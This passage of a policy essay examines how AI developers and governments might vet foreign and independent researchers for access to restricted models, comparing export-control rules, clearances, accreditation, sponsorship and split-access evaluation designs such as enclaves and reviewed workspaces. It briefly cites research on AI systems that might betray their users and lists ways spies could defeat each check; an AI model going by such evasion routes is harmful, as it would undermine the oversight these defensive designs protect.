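Even a change of citizenship may not help. Under the arms rules, giving technical data to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to every country whose citizenship she has ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. The Commerce Department counts only her most recent citizenship. A researcher who was born in Venezuela and became Brazilian as a child would count as both Venezuelan and Brazilian under the arms rules, but only as Brazilian under the Commerce Department's.

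The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes a State Department proposal to count only the citizenships a person currently holds. The proposal would also delete the statement in section 126.18 that nationality does not by itself prohibit access, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*. That statement was still in the regulations in June 2026.

### Help from government vetters

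California's law on investigative reports could stop an AI company from carrying out the deeper checks, because anyone an outside firm investigates can ask for a copy of the report. Khawam and Schnabel quote Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. He told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

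They suggest that Congress override parts of the state law for a few sensitive AI jobs, or that government officials help with the check by searching their own files and sending the company only a recommendation, without revealing any secret information.

President Trump authorised such help in June 2026, a week before the order against Anthropic's models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, confirms that participation is voluntary for companies.

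The memorandum does not specify which jobs would qualify, what the checks would involve or whether they would cover foreign staff. If the checks did cover them, officials might tell a company that a candidate's former employer was a front for a foreign military, or that an alarming-looking institute was harmless. Officials would be less help with someone they had never heard of. If they searched for the biologist's name and found nothing, that would mainly mean American agencies had no file on her. A foreign service could exploit this by choosing a recruit with no history of intelligence work.

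A candidate may also have trouble challenging a mistake. If officials confused her with someone else, the company might see only an unfavourable recommendation, and she might not even be told about it. The memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

Another part of the memorandum could help Americans who live far from a hub. It orders officials to start setting up a reserve of AI specialists from outside government who could help with national security problems when needed. LawAI, a legal think tank, has proposed a similar reserve for emergencies, whose members would get security clearances in advance. Members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year and in many cases keep their usual salary.

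Advance clearance would let people be vetted before they have a job that requires it, which sponsorship rules ordinarily prevent. LawAI puts the usual wait at several months for Secret clearance and six months to more than a year for the most sensitive Top Secret access. A specialist in Nebraska could complete the process at home and be ready when an agency needed her. LawAI leaves non-citizens, who could not get these clearances, out of its report, although it acknowledges that they make up a significant share of AI talent in the United States.

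### Recognising another country's clearance

If a trusted government has already investigated someone, another government could accept the result. In a limited example of this, Section 126.18 exempts a foreign company from asking about an employee's contacts if the company's own government has cleared her. DDTC accepts a clearance at any level.

The section also lets a British or Australian citizen with a second nationality receive some classified defence items without a further American licence. She must hold a British, Australian or American clearance at the equivalent of SECRET or above, work for an approved organisation and, unless she is on military duty, be in one of those three countries. A British-Brazilian engineer with the right clearance could qualify, but someone with only Brazilian citizenship could not.

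Governments could extend this approach to AI evaluations. The AI Security Institute might, for example, accept an Australian clearance from a researcher who had just moved to London, instead of waiting until she had lived in Britain for five years. This would mostly help people from close allies. Brazil's authorities could probably investigate the biologist more easily than British officials could, but Britain would have to trust them to check carefully and to report anything damaging they found.

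Officials could still ask another government for facts without accepting its judgement. Brazil could confirm the biologist's employment and criminal record, while a British officer decided whether to trust her. The two governments would need an agreement to share the information, and she would have to accept that the Brazilian authorities would learn about her application.

If governments fully recognized each other's clearances, a hostile intelligence service could send its recruit through the partner country with the weakest checks. To prevent this, each government would need to inspect the others' methods and reject clearances that fell below its own standard. Recognition may also be slow. LawAI reports that even American agencies sometimes take weeks or months to accept each other's clearances, partly because they interpret the same standards differently.

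### Replacing missing records

The simplest change for Britain would be to make better use of its existing discretion. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the AI Security Institute, advertised for someone to handle the institute's vetting cases. According to a reposted copy of the advert, DSIT's *National Security Vetting Manager at Department for Science Innovation Technology* (2025), the usual five years of residence for SC and ten for DV should be continuous and run up to the start of vetting. But the department encouraged people with gaps to apply and promised to consider them case by case, though it warned that it could not always take their applications forward.

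The advert does not explain what evidence would persuade the department to make an exception. The biologist could offer several substitutes for British records, some of which employers already accept for BPSS.

An applicant from Brazil could start with a Brazilian police certificate, which vetters should confirm with the issuing authority in case it is forged. The certificate would rule out most recorded convictions, but it would not reveal contact with an intelligence service. It is also weak evidence if the suspected threat is the government that issued it, because a state can give its own spy a clean record. Refugees may not be able to safely ask their former government for any documents.

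A Brazilian credit report could show whether an applicant had repaid her loans. The vetter would need a translation and some knowledge of normal borrowing in Brazil. Where most people borrow informally, a good report might reveal little, and an honest person might not have one. Bank statements and tax returns could supply some of the missing information, although an applicant could leave out an account she wanted to hide.

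Vetters could also offer a full interview, which is now mainly reserved for DV, to SC applicants with short British records. The interviewer could ask the biologist about who paid for each research trip, then compare her answers with grant records and publications. Speaking to extra referees from different parts of her life would make it harder for a few friends to agree on a false story, especially if the vetter found some of the referees independently. A well-prepared spy might still get through, and a bitter former supervisor might unfairly damage an honest applicant's case.

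An invented example shows what these substitutes might achieve. Suppose again that 20 in every 1,000 newcomers have something serious to hide and that British records alone would expose one of them. Foreign documents expose 8 of the 20, and interviews and referees expose half of the remaining 12.

| Evidence | Exposed | Still hidden | Share of clean results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers, British records only | 1 | 19 | 1.9% |
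| Newcomers, foreign documents | 8 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Newcomers, documents, interviews and referees | 14 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Lifelong residents, British records | 16 | 4 | 0.4% |

With all the substitutes, a newcomer with a clean result would be only about one and a half times as likely to be hiding something as a lifelong resident. This figure depends on interviews still exposing half the people who get past the document checks. Interviews may expose far fewer if those people are mostly trained agents with official false papers.

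Local offices could handle the identity checks. A vetting authority could pay a consulate or a trusted local firm to examine the biologist's passport and supervise her video interview. The US consulate in São Paulo already sees visa applicants in person. But a local office wouldn't help people who live far from it, and an impostor might bribe its staff.

### Accrediting outside researchers

Vetting people through foreign documents and local checks would still be expensive if every AI developer did it separately. An independent body could instead vet a researcher once and give her a credential that several developers accept. European law is a partial model, because it has regulators decide which researchers may see data that social media companies keep private.

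Under Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, a researcher can apply to the regulator in the country of her research organisation or to the regulator in the country where the platform is based. For most of the largest platforms, the platform's regulator is Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, sets out the rest of the process. The Irish regulator makes the final decision on the researcher and then orders the company to provide the data. The company can ask for changes, which may lead to mediation. Regulators can end access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

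The conditions cover such things as the researcher's institution, her independence from commercial interests and her plans to protect the data, but not her nationality, credit history or years of residence. A foreigner who had just arrived at a Dutch university would therefore apply on the same terms as a colleague who had always lived in the Netherlands.

So far the system has admitted few people, if any. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, but it gives no figure for approvals. Matheson wrote, some time after February 2026, that the Irish regulator had not yet ordered any company to hand over data.

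*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) is a research team's account of applying for TikTok data to study paid political content in the 2024 Romanian presidential election. The three researchers, from two Dutch universities, applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application about 80 working days later because it failed five of seven conditions.

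The team had not proved that its members were university researchers, although they worked full time at the two universities, because their documents were in the wrong language. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* states that the regulator assesses documents only in English or Irish. The team had also given too little detail about its independence, data security, choice of data and publication plans. Two members had taken part in an official pilot of the system, so inexperience does not fully explain the result. But the team admits it applied before regulators had issued much of their guidance, and later applicants may do better.

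Article 40 also has an easier route for public data, such as posts that anyone can read. The Romanian regulator ANCOM says in *Researchers’ access to data, pursuant to Article 40* that this route is open to researchers at non-profit organisations. The platform itself decides whom to admit. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the European Commission found X accepted only 4.7 per cent of requests.

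Researchers did have remedies. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one non-profit access to public data. The European Commission had already fined the company €120 million, partly over its treatment of researchers. Samuel (2026) reports in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* that the Commission accepted X's promise to reform its vetting in July.

X had an obvious reason to refuse people who might criticise it, and an AI developer that chooses who may test its restricted models has a similar conflict of interest. An independent accreditor would reduce that conflict, especially if rejected researchers could appeal. But the regulators' slow start suggests that an independent accreditor would not be enough to make a scheme open.

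A portable credential for AI safety would have to go further than Article 40, under which researchers get approval for a particular project. Developers would have to agree on what the credential proves and how long it lasts, and prevent the use of stolen credentials. If the accreditor mistakenly approved a spy, the spy could gain access to several companies' models. But the accreditor could also withdraw that access everywhere at once, whereas today one company may not know that another has expelled someone.

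### Does sponsorship only move the barrier?

Accreditation often depends on a sponsor, usually an institution that vouches for the researcher and takes some responsibility for her conduct. Critics object that this replaces a barrier for foreigners with one for people who lack an institution or the right contacts.

The Dutch team's experience supports them. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that Article 40 works best as "an institutional application with a researcher’s face". They advise applicants to involve their university's legal officers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, and note that few researchers have ready access to all these people. A professor at a large university in São Paulo might find such help, but an independent researcher in Lagos probably couldn't. Half of the AI access programmes that Lavinda studied would also reject her for not belonging to the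 right kind of institution.

But the relationships and responsibility that make sponsors useful also lead them to exclude people. The State Department explained in 2011 that it trusted employers to screen their regular staff because employers had long relationships with those staff and more legal responsibility for their actions. A sponsor with nothing at risk has little reason to look closely at the people it recommends. If it could lose its own access, it will look harder, but it may then support only people it already knows.

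Sponsorship can still widen access if the alternative is a nationality or residence rule. The São Paulo biologist would fail a British residence rule, but she may well have a university department that would vouch for her. But if a developer that now judges people on their work began to demand a sponsor, an independent researcher would find it harder to get access.

One way to help people without institutions would be to pay an organisation to sponsor them. It could test applicants' skills, check their identity and spend a few months supervising them on less sensitive work. The researcher in Lagos might first report flaws in public models through a service such as HackerOne, which would give the sponsor some evidence of how she handles dangerous findings. A patient spy could build the same record, so the sponsor would still need to ask about the researcher's contacts and limit her access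 at first.

Such an organisation would need money, insurance and developers willing to accept its judgement. If it had only 20 places, it might fill them with people its staff had met at conferences. It could guard against this by judging anonymous work samples before looking at references, and by publishing how many applicants it accepted from each country.

### The methods compared

A contacts test and checks that use her Brazilian records would help the biologist most, because her past is well documented and her main problem is that she spent it in Brazil. The table shows who else might benefit and how someone could get around each method.

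| Method | Where it operates | Who could gain access | Who would still be excluded | How to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts test | Foreign companies with US arms data | Employees without troubling foreign ties | Most freelancers and many people with ties to listed countries | Hide contacts or work for an unlisted country |
| Graded vetting in control plans | Control plans are common in export industries; the AI version is a proposal | Foreign staff at AI companies | Chinese nationals on weapons-related evaluations | Lie on the form or turn disloyal later |
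| Government help with vetting | Authorised in the US by NSPM-11 | Staff of willing companies, possibly including foreigners | Researchers without a participating employer | Use a recruit unknown to US agencies |
| Recognised foreign clearance | Arms trade between the US, UK and Australia | People cleared by a close ally | Citizens of countries without an agreement | Get cleared where checks are weakest |
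| Substitute records | BPSS, and possibly UK clearance decisions made case by case | Newcomers with good foreign records | Refugees and people with few documents | Obtain official false papers |
| Local identity checks | US consulates, for visas | People who cannot easily travel to a hub | People without accepted documents or a nearby office | Bribe staff or use a real identity with hostile intent |
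| Independent accreditation | Article 40(4) in the EU | Researchers whose institutions can support an application | Most independent researchers | Steal a credential or misuse access after approval |
| Sponsorship | UK clearances and some AI access programmes | People whom a trusted organisation will support | People without an institution or contacts | Deceive or recruit the sponsor |

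## Could the work be organised so that fewer people need vetting?

Accreditation, sponsorship and foreign records all help an employer decide whether to trust a person. An employer can also reduce how much it has to trust them by limiting what they can see, copy or run. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) divides personnel security into three parts, of which vetting is only one. Pre-trust measures, such as checks on identity, criminal records and debts, come before an organisation gives somebody access. In-trust measures come afterwards, and include monitoring computer use and giving colleagues a confidential way to report concerns. Foundations are the governance and culture that support the other two.

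The paper is mainly about AI systems that might betray their users, but its model comes from experience with human staff. According to Martin and Mercer, most known human insiders turned against their employer after joining, and deliberate infiltration is less common. This favours in-trust measures. However, known insiders may not be typical, and the authors call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy".

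Monitoring can replace some screening when a theft takes time, as copying a large set of model weights would. It works much less well for a dangerous result that someone can take in at a glance, because a log may record who read it, but the reader will still remember it. Limiting access can prevent such leaks by keeping people from seeing the result at all. However, Martin and Mercer warn that determined insiders can usually find a way around access controls.

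### Splitting a project by sensitivity

Staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the American nuclear stockpile, know which questions might come from someone trying to build a bomb, but much of what they know is classified. Anthropic wanted to detect such questions without sharing its users' conversations with the government. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the two organisations divided the work.

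NNSA staff began testing Claude in April 2024, in what Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes as a top secret environment. After a year of tests, they gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written at a classification level that allowed them to share it. Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. They tried it on hundreds of artificial prompts, and NNSA staff checked the labels.

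The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, whereas real conversations about nuclear weapons are mostly innocent. By August 2025, Anthropic had put the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). It wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East, but a second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, corrected these mistakes.

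The split let Anthropic's engineers build the tool without learning nuclear secrets, but they had to take the list on trust. If NNSA staff left out a warning sign because it was too secret to share, nobody at Anthropic would know what the classifier was missing. Somebody with full access also has to decide how to divide a project, and may misjudge it. Several harmless-looking pieces can reveal a secret when one person collects them.

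### Harmless stand-ins and open models

Researchers can often build and debug a test without the dangerous material. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, rehearsed a confidential evaluation. They used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, and a public set of biology questions. After setup, the run took less than two hours. The rehearsal showed that the procedure worked, but a result on GPT-2 doesn't show how risky a leading model is.

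Researchers can also use proxy questions in place of dangerous ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests with WMDP-Biology, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions meant to indicate hazardous knowledge. The testers used Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Running such tests on an open model requires no vetting.

A model that scores well on such a test might not help anyone in a laboratory. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests that researchers first check how well results on a safe task predict results on similar tasks, and extend the findings to less similar tasks only if the safe task's results explain more than a quarter of the variation. A test could meet that standard and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

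The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that used planning as a proxy for practical work. The trial compared how much an AI model called Beam and the open model Kimi K3 helped novices plan the production of a biological weapon. Nobody entered a laboratory, so it could not measure practical skill, access to equipment or whether the plans would work. The report concludes that neither model gave material help, but the trial was small and had one significant outlier, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The plans might also be dangerous, so the experts who graded them would still need to be trustworthy.

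Laboratory studies match the real risk more closely. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot with participants who had never worked in a laboratory. But *BioTIER* (2026) points out that such studies are expensive, slow and ethically constrained. Participants also have to attend in person. Results so far are mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study in which AI without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, whereas earlier studies had found little or no effect.

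### Interfaces that withhold the weights

An outside researcher can test a restricted model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets the researcher send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access lets her examine and change the model's internal workings. The table draws on the paper and shows which research an interface can support.

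| Research task | What it needs | Can an interface provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and score the answers | Prompts and answers | Yes |
| Estimate how likely a rare answer is | Probabilities for each next piece of text | Yes, but they may reveal the model's size and design |
| Draw out hidden abilities by further training | Training on the developer's servers | Yes, but a leak of the training methods could help attackers |
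| Study or alter the model's internal signals | Activations and gradients | With special software, but an attacker could use them to reconstruct parts of the model |
| Repeat tests offline on a copy the developer cannot change | The weights themselves | No |

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it works, and gradients show how small changes to the weights would change its output.

Developers can log who connects and what they do, give each person only the access their task requires, and use accounts that expire. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably control the added risk. The measures would not stop a researcher from memorising an answer, and a malicious researcher with access to an unprotected model could use it to plan a cyberattack before anyone read the log.

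Anthropic has given government testers at CAISI and the AI Security Institute much of this access. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, they received versions of its models with no safeguards, details of known weaknesses and live scores from its safety classifiers. Most outsiders get far less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes grey-box and white-box access as highly limited and says outside access in general depends on the developer's discretion. Even the AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

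Logging also creates a problem for the evaluator, because the developer can read her questions. The developer could then train the model on them, by accident or on purpose, and spoil the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) criticises earlier proposals because they protect developers' secrets but neglect those of evaluators.

A recent pilot protected both. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts what it holds in memory. Their method has several steps:

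- The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of its software, which the developer and the evaluator each check.
- The developer uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the questions. Each can supply a fake version beforehand so that the other can write compatible code.
- Both sides review the code, and the enclave runs it only if both approve.
- The enclave releases the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them, and then shuts down.

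One evaluator, AVERI, is a non-profit that studies how to audit AI. It used questions on weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with private questions about harmful content in a local context.

Trask and colleagues cite an estimate from the chip-maker NVIDIA that encryption adds less than 5 per cent to computing costs. Legal agreements and code review took more effort. AVERI could not see some of Google's code and relied partly on Google's services to verify the enclave's software, so it still had to trust the company it was testing. Most of the authors work for Google or OpenMined, whose software the pilot used.

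The enclave did not reduce the number of people who needed to be trusted with dangerous answers, because AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them. It also stopped Google from watching the questions for misuse, so any limits had to be in the code that both sides approved.

Better tools may need more money than research funders usually offer. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI security research. The respondents rated access control and confidential computing, the technology behind enclaves, as highly important but unlikely to make much progress with $10 million over two years. Only a few people rated each area.

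### Remote workspaces with reviewed results

In a secure workspace, a researcher analyses sensitive material on someone else's servers and can take out only what a reviewer approves. British health researchers have tested this on a large scale. According to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY in brief* (2025), the OpenSAFELY service gives researchers dummy data to develop their code on, then runs the code on patients' real medical records. The researchers see tables and summary statistics through a remote desktop, but never the records.

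Two trained checkers must approve each result before it leaves the system. Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports that most checks take less than 30 minutes and that researchers get most requests back within a week. The service still requires some vetting, since NHS England approves every user and project.

UK Biobank, which holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers, ran a similar workspace without this final check. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned it that someone was offering participants' data for sale on a Chinese website. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) traces three listings to projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, according to the hospitals, unregistered people had used a registered colleague's login. They could export the data because nobody checked whether a file of "results" contained participants'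 records. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, which did not include names or addresses.

UK Biobank closed the platform to every researcher, including those who had followed the rules. Its *UKB-RAP* set out a phased reopening from September, at first without downloads, and a six-month extension for all projects. Limited manual checks were to follow later in the year, with automated ones by early 2027. Honest researchers lost months of work because UK Biobank added the checks after a breach.

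Even good output checks can't stop someone from photographing a screen. OpenSAFELY reduces this risk by showing only summaries, but an AI safety researcher often has to read the model's answers. These answers would also be harder to approve, because the reviewer must judge whether a paragraph about biology would help an attacker, while a health-data checker can look for small groups of identifiable patients. The reviewer would need expert knowledge and full vetting, and might take much longer than 30 minutes.

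### A team with a member in Nairobi

A made-up project shows how these methods could work together. A team of six wants to know whether an unreleased model would help people misuse biology. One member, Achieng, is a statistician in Nairobi, and most of the others work in London. The whole project takes 1,000 hours.

| Task | Hours | Access needed | Can Achieng do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the method and scoring rules | 300 | No vetting | Yes |
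| Build the test and try it on an open model with harmless questions | 350 | No vetting | Yes |
| Run the approved test on the restricted model and analyse total scores | 150 | Identity check | Yes, through a logged interface |
| Write the restricted questions and review the answers | 150 | Full review | Only after a full review |
| Look after the weights | 50 | Full review and a post at the developer | No, but she doesn't need to |

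Achieng could take part in 650 hours of the work with no vetting and 800 with an identity check. If the team had not divided the project, all six members might have needed a full review. Only three do: the two who handle the questions and answers and the one who looks after the weights.

The identity check lets the developer link each entry in the log to a real person. A single check at the start would not stop a colleague from borrowing her login, as happened at UK Biobank, so the interface should confirm who she is each time. The developer would also need to check whether export law allows it to give her this access in Kenya.

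Comparing total scores can reveal results on individual questions. If the interface let Achieng remove a question and the number of correct answers fell from 40 to 39, she would know the model had answered that question correctly. The team therefore fixes the set of questions before the run and releases only one total.

She also needs to know whether the automatic scoring is accurate. Her colleagues in London read a random sample of the restricted answers and tell her that a quarter of those marked correct were too vague to be useful. If the model scored 40 per cent, she can lower the estimate to about 30 per cent without reading any answers herself, assuming the scoring rejected no good answers.

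A private developer could accept Kenyan records for the full review. But if the British government had classified the answers, she would normally have to meet the same residence requirement as the São Paulo biologist, and her work on the project would not count towards it.

### Does this create a lower class of researcher?

Achieng could do most kinds of work on the project and still have no say in how to interpret the answers. Only her colleagues in London would see the decisive evidence, so she could not defend the team's conclusion from her own knowledge or notice a pattern that nobody had thought to count. Employers may later prefer people who have handled restricted results, which would give her colleagues another advantage. The arrangement is meant to reduce the exclusion of researchers outside the main hubs, but it would reproduce that exclusion if most people with full access are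 British or American.

The loss may affect the findings too. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reveals dangerous abilities that researchers can miss if they only question a model and read its answers. A researcher who sees only total scores could therefore conclude that a model is safe when a colleague with more access would know it is not.

Supporters of graded access can reply that it lets a researcher build a record of trust. After logging Achieng's work for two years, a developer would know a good deal about how she handles confidential material, including whether she reports it when she is mistakenly given too much access. An employer that admits only fully vetted people would never have given her the chance to build that record.

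Martin and Mercer list four aspects of trustworthiness: good intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Achieng's record would be good evidence of her competence and consistency, but much weaker evidence of her intentions, particularly if she had never had access to anything worth stealing. Her circumstances could also change. The developer would still need to review her before she read restricted answers, though it would have more to go on than a questionnaire and a few references.

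Rewarding a good record with ever wider access also risks what security specialists call privilege creep. People keep old permissions as they move between projects, until a few can reach far more than they need. A developer could avoid this by ending Achieng's access after each project while keeping her record.

The reply works only if she can move up. A developer could promise, for example, that anyone who completes two successful projects may apply for a full review, with a decision within three months and a chance to appeal. Without such a promise, the objection is right, because she could do careful work for years and never see the results that matter.
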